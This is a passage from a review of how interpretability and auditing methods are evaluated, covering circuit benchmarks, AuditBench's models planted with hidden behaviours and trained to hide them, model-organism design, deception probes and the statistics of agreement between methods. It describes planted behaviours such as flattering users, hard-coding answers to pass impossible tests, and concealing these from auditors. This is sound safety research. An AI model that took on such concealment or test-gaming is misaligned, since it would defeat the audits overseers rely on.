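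In the *circuit localisation* track, each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model's connections. The benchmark calculates each circuit's faithfulness and summarises the results with two measures. The first is how far faithfulness is from 1 across all sizes, so lower is better. The second is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The area can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer will outperform the full model.

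Attribution methods did well. On the names task in GPT-2, circuits found by attribution patching had a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Part of this success comes from using the same replacement activations as the test. MIB replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, and attribution patching's distance rose to 0.29 when it used averages instead.

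Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always produce a better circuit than estimating it. On the names task in Qwen 2.5, patching every connection gave an area of 1.21, worse than the 1.63 from an estimate based on integrated gradients. Exact patching still measures connections one at a time, so it misses their joint effects.

Entries in the competition improved some of these scores, but no method won overall. One team averaged the scores from several methods, which gave the largest areas in the three settings where the team tried it. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the names task, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where ordinary attribution patching gave 0.09. A third method gave a distance of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same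 task in Qwen.

The *causal variable localisation* track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Researchers swap the part of the activation that the method identifies between two prompts and measure how often the answer changes as expected. The table gives this rate as a percentage for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

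| Part swapped | City's country | Carried digit in addition | Position of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| Selected SAE features | 50 | 38 | 58 |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 53 | 47 | 66 |
| Directions learned from labelled examples | 58 | 54 | 77 |
| The same, with non-linear training (competition entry) | 70 | no entry | 81 |

SAE features did worse than the activation's own dimensions. The non-linear method did best, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as with very flexible matchings in causal abstraction. A simpler version with much less capacity also scored 70 on countries, which is mildly reassuring but does not replace a control in which the model lacks the variable.

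### An investigator with interchangeable tools

Neither benchmark resembles an audit, in which the investigator doesn't know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters users, one favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one hard-codes answers to pass impossible coding tests.

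They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess:

- **Planting.** The model learned either from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
- **Concealment.** The model either imitated replies that gave nothing away (SFT) or trained with a method, KTO, that also penalised confessions.

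Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each configuration had 16 attempts at each target.

| Investigator's tools | Success over all 56 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and batches of raw text completions | 58.0 |
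| Chat and batches of messages the target writes as the user | 53.2 |
| Chat and batches of replies with forced opening words | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools are all black-box. Each uses another model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and run the target on them. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

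The training method mattered as much as the tool. Models trained on documents, with SFT concealment, were the easiest to audit, and tools succeeded on them 51.3 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on conversations, with KTO concealment, were the hardest, at 22.2 per cent. The raw-completion tool succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time on the two document-trained groups. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained groups. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce those documents when it continues raw text, and a naturally misaligned model might not have this weakness.

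The effect of white-box tools also depended on the group of models. The five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on the models with KTO concealment. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful, each beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

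These averages hide differences in what each tool finds. With the Petri transcripts, the investigator found that a model defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 with chat alone. Only the batches of user messages reliably exposed a model that gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. When the target wrote as the user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour.

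SAEs helped find a bias against AI regulation, raising success on one model from 1 of 16 attempts to 8. Activation oracles reached 14 on the same model and two of the black-box tools reached 15, so finding the bias did not require an SAE.

The comparison doesn't give white-box and black-box tools an equal budget. The black-box batch tools can run the target on 100 new inputs per call, and the investigator can direct them with a hint. The SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools return fixed readings from 50 generic prompts, and the investigator can't request one from a conversation that looks suspicious. The 25,000-token limit doesn't correct for this difference because it excludes tool output. Some of the black-box advantage may come from the number and relevance of the prompts.

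*AuditBench* has since become a standard test. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of weights that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. With the same kind of investigator, it reports better results than every white-box and black-box tool. *WaXup* (2026) trains a similar reporter and found that an ordinary reporter quickly memorised the 520 models it was trained on. Adding merged versions of those models to the training data made the reporter more accurate on *AuditBench*.

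### The agent's contribution

An investigator agent's success rate depends on its own skill as well as on how useful the tool is. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well in simple tests often failed to help the agent, and they describe three causes.

The agent may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, Haiku never called it. The agent may also waste effort on false leads. Honesty steering often made targets confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent then pursued those confessions. Finally, the agent may see good evidence without drawing the right conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

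A low score can mean that the tool found nothing, or that the small model acting as investigator could not interpret what the tool found. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, or might need them less because it asks better questions. Either may change the ranking of the tools.

Researchers can separate the two by scoring the tool's output directly. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a classifier the hidden behaviour and used it to judge whether each output was strong evidence for that behaviour. This removes the need to come up with the right hypothesis. In *Pando*, field scores from RelP and plain gradients distinguished fields in the rule from other fields with an AUROC above 0.79, whereas SAE scores stayed near 0.50. GPT-5.1 had no part in this calculation, so it can't have caused the SAEs' failure there.

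### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The team knew these tools well because Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and all three co-authors had helped develop natural language autoencoders.

Without a planted answer, they needed another source of truth, and they obtained it by editing prompts:

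1. They ran a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 replies to each.
2. Another model picked out unexpected behaviour in the replies.
3. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. A separate judge reviewed how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in one of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model about what the code did.

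A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicts whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" for edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" for edits that changed it by at most 15. The "no" cases are hard to rule out at a glance because the investigating agent had picked each edit as worth trying.

The predictor always received the original conversation. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions on either model tested. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

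The tools changed individual predictions, but the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The function and the mistake were already in the conversation given to the predictor, so a description that mentioned both added little.

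The result covers three tools that read activations. The test excluded patching and steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. It also left out gradient attribution, the one family of methods that helped in *Pando*. The test covers only behaviour that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and in those cases an auditor could just make the edit. Interpretability is most valuable where no such edit exists, for example in deciding whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for these harder ones.

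Supporters of these tools often reply that their purpose is to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore re-examined the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, which weakens the evidence that the tool was necessary. The re-examination did not measure whether the tool's output would have saved investigators time in choosing which plausible guess to pursue first.

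### How the planting changes the result

The contrast with planted behaviours probably arises because narrow fine-tuning, which trains a finished model intensively on one behaviour, leaves traces in activations even on unrelated prompts. An investigator looking for the secret word in a model that hides one can look for a concept that is active at the start of the reply but absent from the conversation. This strategy would fail for randomNum because the cause was in the prompt and nothing looked out of place.

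In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily tools find it. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the versions displayed it about equally often. Differences between versions in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come mainly from the training method.

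Versions of the model were often hardest to interpret when the quirk had been mixed into the original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8 per cent of tests on these versions, compared with an average of 41.1 per cent over all seven methods.

Copying a quirk into another model also made it harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models to imitate the replies of the quirky ones. Activation oracles succeeded on these copies 16.3 per cent of the time, about two-fifths as often as on the originals. For copies of models trained on preference pairs after their normal training was complete, the rate was 6.0 per cent. This may be because the original training texts had an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace, while the copies learned only from ordinary-sounding replies.

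No simple rule predicts which version will be hard. Diluting the training data with unrelated text lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods changed between quirks, between tools and between the two base models. Reshuffling the training data hardly changed the scores, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training does not explain the differences between versions. The quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to a large model with a dangerous behaviour.

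Planting can also fail or have side effects, in which case the known answer is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 11.2 per cent of the examples in their original KTO data had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models invented user messages at the end of their replies, and the researchers had to retrain them and repeat every experiment. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, built on Qwen 3 14B. It counted a model as clearly displaying its documented behaviour if the model showed it on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and much more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven met this standard, so a tool that found nothing in the other six may not have missed anything.

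Narrow fine-tuning tends to make a behaviour easier to read, so a tool's success on one kind of model organism is weak evidence that it would find a behaviour that developed during ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues argue that a failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to work in a real audit. Their argument is weaker for tools that depend on earlier training. A public dictionary may miss a newly planted rule but still contain features for behaviour the model already had when the dictionary was trained.

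How much the objection matters also depends on what the auditor is worried about. Someone who secretly fine-tunes a model to favour a company or a government would be planting a behaviour much as *AuditBench* does, and tools that detect traces of narrow training could expose it. Szablewski and colleagues found that detection usually worked best when the investigator could compare the model's activations with those of an earlier version without the quirk. A developer investigating tampering may have that earlier version, but there may be no clean version to compare if the behaviour emerged gradually over the whole of training.

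## Checking one finding with several methods

For most claims about a model, researchers have no planted answer to check against, so they often try a second method and treat agreement as confirmation. The second method adds less when the two often make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Each of two methods confirms 80 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. Either method alone confirms 80 true claims and 90 false ones, so a claim it confirms has a 47 per cent chance of being true.

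If p is each method's false positive rate and r is the correlation between their false positives, the chance that both confirm a false claim is

p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.01 when the errors are independent and 0.055 when r is 0.5.

| Correlation between false positives | True claims both confirm | False claims both confirm | Chance that a claim both confirm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
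| 0 | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 64 | 17 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 50 | 56% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of shared false positives, because independent methods produce so few. The table assumes that the methods detect true claims independently. If their detections also correlated at 0.5, the table's last figure would be 59 per cent. If one method confirms a claim and an independent one rejects it, the probability that the claim is true falls from 47 to 16 per cent.

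Checking a finding with two methods helps less if they tend to make the same false claims. Their overall agreement rate does not measure this tendency, since two good methods will often agree because both are usually right. Overall agreement can also be high because both methods usually answer "no". *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) compared a linear probe with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction. The two gave the same label to 86 to 92 per cent of samples, but the probe's label was positive for only 11 to 21 per cent, so a tool that always answered "no" would have agreed with it on 79 to 89 per cent. On another task, two tools agreed 93 to 96 per cent of the time, but one had been trained on the other's labels.

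### Assumptions that methods share

Methods tend to make the same mistakes when they rest on the same assumptions. Linear probes, SAEs and most steering methods all look for straight directions, so they can all misdescribe a concept stored along a curve. Methods that use the same dataset share its confounds. For example, an excess of role-play in the data that skews a deception probe can also skew a search for the dictionary feature that best separates the classes. Methods applied only to the same layer all miss what happens in other layers.

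Some scores are so closely related that their agreement adds no evidence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that the correlation between a single feature and an output determines the feature's probe coefficient, apart from scale. For a yes-or-no output, the difference between the class averages also determines the coefficient, apart from scale.

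Less closely related methods can still share a blind spot. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes both probes and the logit lens as associational, so their agreement can't show that the model uses what they find. Joshi and colleagues list assumptions that researchers rarely state when they use interventions or dictionaries, such as that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway, or that SAE training recovers the model's own features.

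Methods from the same family also tend to agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared ways of scoring which training examples influenced an output. Scores from gradient-based methods had almost no correlation with scores from methods based on the similarity of text representations. A vote among methods could therefore depend on how many come from each family.

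When methods disagree, an outside criterion can settle the matter better than counting how many methods support each answer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of how far language models share representations across languages. One measure keeps only the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variance. It gave 0.03 to both XGLM, trained on 30 languages, and OPT, trained mostly on English. Another, based on nearest neighbours in the full activation space, gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. When the researchers trained both models on English tasks and tested them in other languages, XGLM did clearly better, which supports the second measure.

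The first measure also gave misleadingly high scores for several other models. In those models, two dimensions held 98 per cent of the variance, but most of the information about which language a text was in lay outside them. The measure discarded that information, which would have separated the languages.

### Comparing methods through interventions

Methods are hard to compare when one gives a probability, another a list of tokens and a third a set of dictionary features. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, addressed this by treating four methods as pairs of an encoder and a decoder:

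z = σ(aD), a′ = z′D⁻¹

The encoder D turns an activation a into features z. The researcher edits one feature to get z′. The decoder D⁻¹ turns z′ back into an activation, and the model continues from there. An SAE already has a decoder. Bhalla and colleagues constructed approximate inverses for the logit lens and the tuned lens, and they treated a probe as a dictionary with one entry.

They then raised a feature such as "references to Paris" and measured how often the topic appeared in the model's text and whether the text stayed coherent. To make the comparison fair, they matched the methods by how far each edit moved the activation. Across four models, the two lenses did better than SAEs and probes on simple, concrete topics. But edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

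The framework compares different methods by testing how well each can control the model. An edit can pass this test by activating a normally dormant pathway, so success doesn't establish that the model ordinarily uses that pathway. Concrete topics also favor the lenses because they have an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

### Features selected by a probe and by a gradient

*Decodability is Not Causality* used interventions to compare two ways of selecting features from one dictionary. Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements true or false after being told to answer deceptively. The dictionary had 16,384 features at layer 20, and a linear probe at that layer separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

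The first ranking scored each feature by how closely its direction dᵢ aligned with the probe's direction w, using |w·dᵢ|. The second used the size of the gradient of the model's logit difference ("True" minus "False") with respect to the feature's activation. The top 100 features of each ranking had only 12 in common, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance. The overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features.

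The next experiment removed 16 features at a time and recorded how often the model's answer changed and how much the probe's output moved relative to its usual size.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
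| Largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Features that ranked high in both rankings changed about twice as many answers as the top features of either, even though the researchers had to go further down both lists to find 16 of them. The advantage was smaller on held-out statements, where shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

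The best selection rule used each feature's alignment with the probe and how active the feature was, without the gradient ranking. Alignment alone is not enough, because removing a feature that rarely fires does almost nothing, even if it aligns perfectly with the probe. The gradient ranking also ignores how active a feature is, because it measures only the effect of a small change in the feature. Accounting for activity in the probe ranking helped more than combining the two rankings.

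Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction itself did affect the model. Neither this result nor the table shows that the features carry out deception. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary.

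### Why a probe and an ablation disagree

Guo and colleagues worked out where such disagreements come from. A linear probe fitted to one feature implies a prediction: if an intervention lowers the feature by a certain amount, the output should change by that amount times the probe's coefficient. Call this prediction ρ. The gradient estimate of the intervention's effect, as in attribution patching but averaged over prompts, is

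α = E[Δ · ∇F]

where Δ is now the change to the activations and F is the output. The gap between ρ and α is exactly

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The **Stein residual**, s, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the model's local slopes. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The fitted slope is 1, but the slope at each observed point is 0.
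- The **omitted-variable term**, c, arises because other parts of the activation vary along with the feature across prompts, while the intervention changes only some of them. Suppose two numbers are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a coefficient of 1, but changing the first alone does nothing.
- The **edit-gradient covariance**, e, arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on half the prompts, where the gradient is 1, and the value 0 on the rest, where the gradient is 0. Setting it to zero lowers the average output by 1. Multiplying the average change, −1, by the average gradient, 0.5, gives a drop of only 0.5. This term is zero for steering that adds the same vector on every prompt.

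Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from a statistical importance test on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers, which gave 756 feature-task pairs. For 208 of these, ablating the feature had a negligible effect according to the gradient estimate. For the other 548, the probe implied a change in the right direction in 217 cases, the wrong direction in 114, and negligible or no change in 217.

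The signs were opposite in 11 to 24 per cent of all pairs, depending on the model. When the signs agreed, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11. Nearly all the cases where the probe implied no change occurred because it used activations only from the last token of the prompt, while the feature was active only on earlier tokens. These cases fall under the omitted-variable term.

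These figures compare the probe with a gradient estimate, which has its own biases. Guo and colleagues therefore also ran the ablations. For the ablations that changed the output, the gradient estimate gave the correct sign of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

The probe coefficient and the gradient estimate were both clearly different from zero for 141 pairs, and they had opposite signs in 27 of them. Some of these sign errors may be noise, because the prompts came in small groups that shared an answer and a length. In a related steering test, the researchers observed fewer opposite signs than sampling noise alone would have produced.

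### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

Two studies can reach contradictory conclusions even when both measured correctly. Lan and colleagues cite a dispute between two teams as a reason for auditing interpretability research. Both teams studied small networks trained on group operations. One such group is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the result of performing both.

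Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the answer that matches the product. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights combined the entries of one family of matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. A neuron stays near zero when the correct answer belongs to its class, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside it.

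In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in every network they examined. The two observations were compatible, but neither earlier team had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights show both patterns only if they follow a more specific structure, in which the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors.

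This structure also explained why networks learn one family of matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common family rearranges a set of five vectors, and the rare one rearranges a set of ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second takes 100.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results again favored the account. The interventions' success was therefore weak evidence for the account, although their failure could have counted against it.

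Wu and colleagues therefore used a different test, turning each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. Across 100 networks, the account based on classes never guaranteed more than 0 per cent. The new account guaranteed nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which were found to deviate from it. A weak guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the program may rely on overly pessimistic assumptions about what the explanation does not cover.

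### Separating the concept from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two measurements agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* requires measuring every trait with every method and correlating all the results.

For example, a researcher might score 200 attention heads for their part in refusal and in flattery, using both a probe and an ablation. The numbers here are invented:

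| | Refusal, probe | Flattery, probe | Refusal, ablation | Flattery, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal, probe** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Flattery, probe** | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| **Refusal, ablation** | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| **Flattery, ablation** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.86) |

The figures in brackets show how well each measurement agrees with itself on fresh data. All are high, so random error is not the main problem. Scores for the same concept from different methods correlate at 0.35 and 0.30, averaging 0.325. Scores for different concepts from the same method correlate at 0.70 and 0.60, averaging 0.65. When both the concept and the method differ, the average correlation is 0.175. Sharing a concept therefore adds about 0.15 to the correlation, and sharing a method adds about 0.475.

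A researcher who looked only at refusal would see a correlation of 0.35 between the probe and the ablation and might take it as modest confirmation. The full matrix shows that these scores depend much more on the method than on the concept. If the methods worked well, the highest correlations outside the brackets would be between scores for the same concept.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. The benchmarks don't cover every combination of concept and method, so the researchers compared groups of them. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, which is meant to measure bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

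No published study seems to have used the full matrix to compare probes, patching and dictionaries. The closest is *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to the scores researchers use to grade explanations. Different faithfulness scores correlated at about 0.5 on average. The correlation was higher when two scores changed the activations or measured the output in the same way, which suggests that the choice of method affects the scores. Faithfulness scores correlated with readability scores at 0.3 or less, as they should if the two are separate qualities.

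### A protocol for checking a claim

The steps below combine recommendations from several sources. Steps 2 and 8 follow from the arithmetic of agreement and do not come from a published protocol.

1. State the claim as the effect of a specific intervention, for example that removing a certain direction at layer 20 will change at least 10 per cent of refusals. Guo and colleagues recommend evaluating scores against a named intervention.
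2. List what each method assumes, and choose methods with as few assumptions in common as possible. The lists by Joshi and colleagues are a starting point.
3. Run each method on a null model, as Lan and colleagues advise, and on models with known answers, such as those that Zhong and colleagues built. Count how often two methods produce a false positive on the same case. The accuracy of each tool that Zhong and colleagues tested varied by less than five percentage points across three kinds of decision, so error rates may carry over between similar tasks.
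4. Select features on one set of prompts and test them on another, as Guo and colleagues did. Lan and colleagues also recommend varying the kind of prompt.
5. Follow any correlational result with an ablation or a patch. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares the result with removing the same number of random features, and checks that the model still gives a valid answer.
6. Repeat the confirming experiment on a network that the explanation cannot fit, as Wu and colleagues did. If it succeeds there too, it does not support the explanation.
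7. If the methods disagree, calculate the three terms that Guo and colleagues define, to see whether the gap comes from curvature, from parts of the activation that the probe left out, or from edits that vary between prompts. Then look for a structure that would produce both results, as Wu and colleagues found for the permutation networks.
8. If the methods agree, calculate how likely the claim is to be true from the shared false positives counted in step 3. Without that count, give the result for several correlations, since the same agreement can mean 88 per cent or 56 per cent.

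## Recording assumptions, failures and limits

Several steps of that protocol depend on facts from earlier studies, such as what a method assumes and where it has failed. These facts are hard to collect. Someone who wants to reuse a deception probe may find its accuracy in one paper, a confound in another and a corrected alarm threshold in a third. Lan and colleagues add that researchers often post corrections and failed replications in blog comments, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers rarely find them.

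### A worked example

To track a method's biases over time, researchers would have to record at least six things about each result: the quantity measured, the assumptions, the models and inputs tested, the known failures, the coverage and the explanations not yet ruled out. The table gives an example for Kumar's probes for instructed lies in Gemma 3. It is not a published record, but its figures come from the studies described earlier.

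| Entry | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | AUROC for telling an instruction to lie from an instruction to be honest: at least 0.998. This is evidence of association only. |
| Assumptions | (1) A model told to lie does lie. (2) One straight direction separates the two conditions. (3) Replies in use resemble the test replies. |
| Models and inputs | Four sizes of Gemma 3, answering factual questions |
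| Known failures | Assumption 1 fails in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples. Assumption 3 fails for other writing styles, where average AUROC on the largest model is 0.485. |
| Coverage | Instructed lies: nearly perfect ranking. Lies told under pressure: 0.147, worse than chance. Share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate: to be added. |
| Open alternatives | The probes may detect an intention to deceive or only the wording of the prompt. The failure on other styles may come from narrow training data or from the choice of layer. |
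| Claim supported | The probes can tell these two instructions apart on questions like those tested. |

The claim in the last row is much weaker than "the probes detect lies", which a reader could easily conclude from the AUROC of 0.998 alone. The record also shows where to add new evidence. For example, Von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests, which favoured the prompt-wording explanation for a similar probe, could have gone into the entry for open alternatives.

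Joshi and colleagues offer authors a seven-item checklist that overlaps with this record. Four items are for the quantity measured, the rung of Pearl's ladder that the method reaches, the rung that the claim needs, and whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's. The other three are for alternatives not ruled out, conditions varied, and the range of cases to which the claim applies. The checklist has no item for coverage or for failures that other people discover after publication.

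### What published papers disclose

Two 2026 studies examined how often papers provide this kind of information. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway.

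One person coded ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse dictionaries, causal abstraction and probing. Two of the abstracts made an explicit causal claim without giving its basis, and the other eight implied one. The coder counted phrases such as "causal interventions" as method names rather than explicit claims. Under a looser rule, three more abstracts would count as making explicit claims, also without a stated basis. The table shows the other three results as numbers of papers.

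| What the coder looked for | Yes | In part | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section that lists the identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have proved an assumption false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A distinction between a good score and the assumptions behind the causal claim | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers that made the distinction were mainly critiques of existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on patching illusions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the omissions are in the field.

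Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and report that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper contains such a section. The only evidence for that claim is the ten-paper audit, which searched the main text. Of the 30 papers, between 19 and 26 treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

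### Claims stronger than their methods

The pilot survey by Joshi and colleagues measured how often a claim's wording goes further than the method behind it. It covered 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted the claims and placed both the method and the wording on Pearl's ladder. A linear probe counts as rung 1 and activation patching as rung 2. For wording, "predicts" is on rung 1, "causally affects" on rung 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" on rung 3. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

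By this measure, 53.5 per cent of the claims had a gap. Most gaps were one rung, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". The gap was two rungs in 12.4 per cent of claims, as when a probing result is described as showing that a model "encodes" something. Lack of space does not seem to be the reason, since the rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent). The rate averaged 64 per cent in papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent in applied papers.

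These figures depend heavily on which model does the coding. Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and instructions to seven language models, including a fresh run of Opus 4.5. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large, and was 41.9 per cent in the new Opus run. All seven models agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8 per cent of claims. Even that agreement may reflect a shared bias, because the models were probably trained on much of the same interpretability literature. Humans had a limited role, which included defining the rungs, reviewing the worked examples and setting up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. The check led to corrections in 16 per cent of those claims, mostly to where in the paper a claim appeared.

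The coding rules also tend to raise the rate. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that only one circuit exists, even if the author just means the one described in the paper. If the 12 claims that rest on such conventions are counted as having no gap, the rate falls to 47.0 per cent. The survey's codebook also puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. A probing paper that used the word could therefore pass the checklist and still be counted as having a two-rung gap in the survey.

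Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. A paper can overstate a sound result, and one paper in their worked examples had a gap even though several groups had replicated its findings. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that readers can't reliably infer from words such as "encodes" what kind of experiment a paper reports.

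Neither study covered system cards, the documents that AI developers publish about new models, so neither provides evidence on whether developers state these limits when they use interpretability results to support a release. Stating them matters more in a system card than in most papers, because readers may treat a clean result as a reason to trust the model. For example, a card that reported a clean result from attribution graphs would need to repeat Lindsey and colleagues' warning that such a result is only modest evidence of safety.

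### Checklists for authors

Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would have to:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
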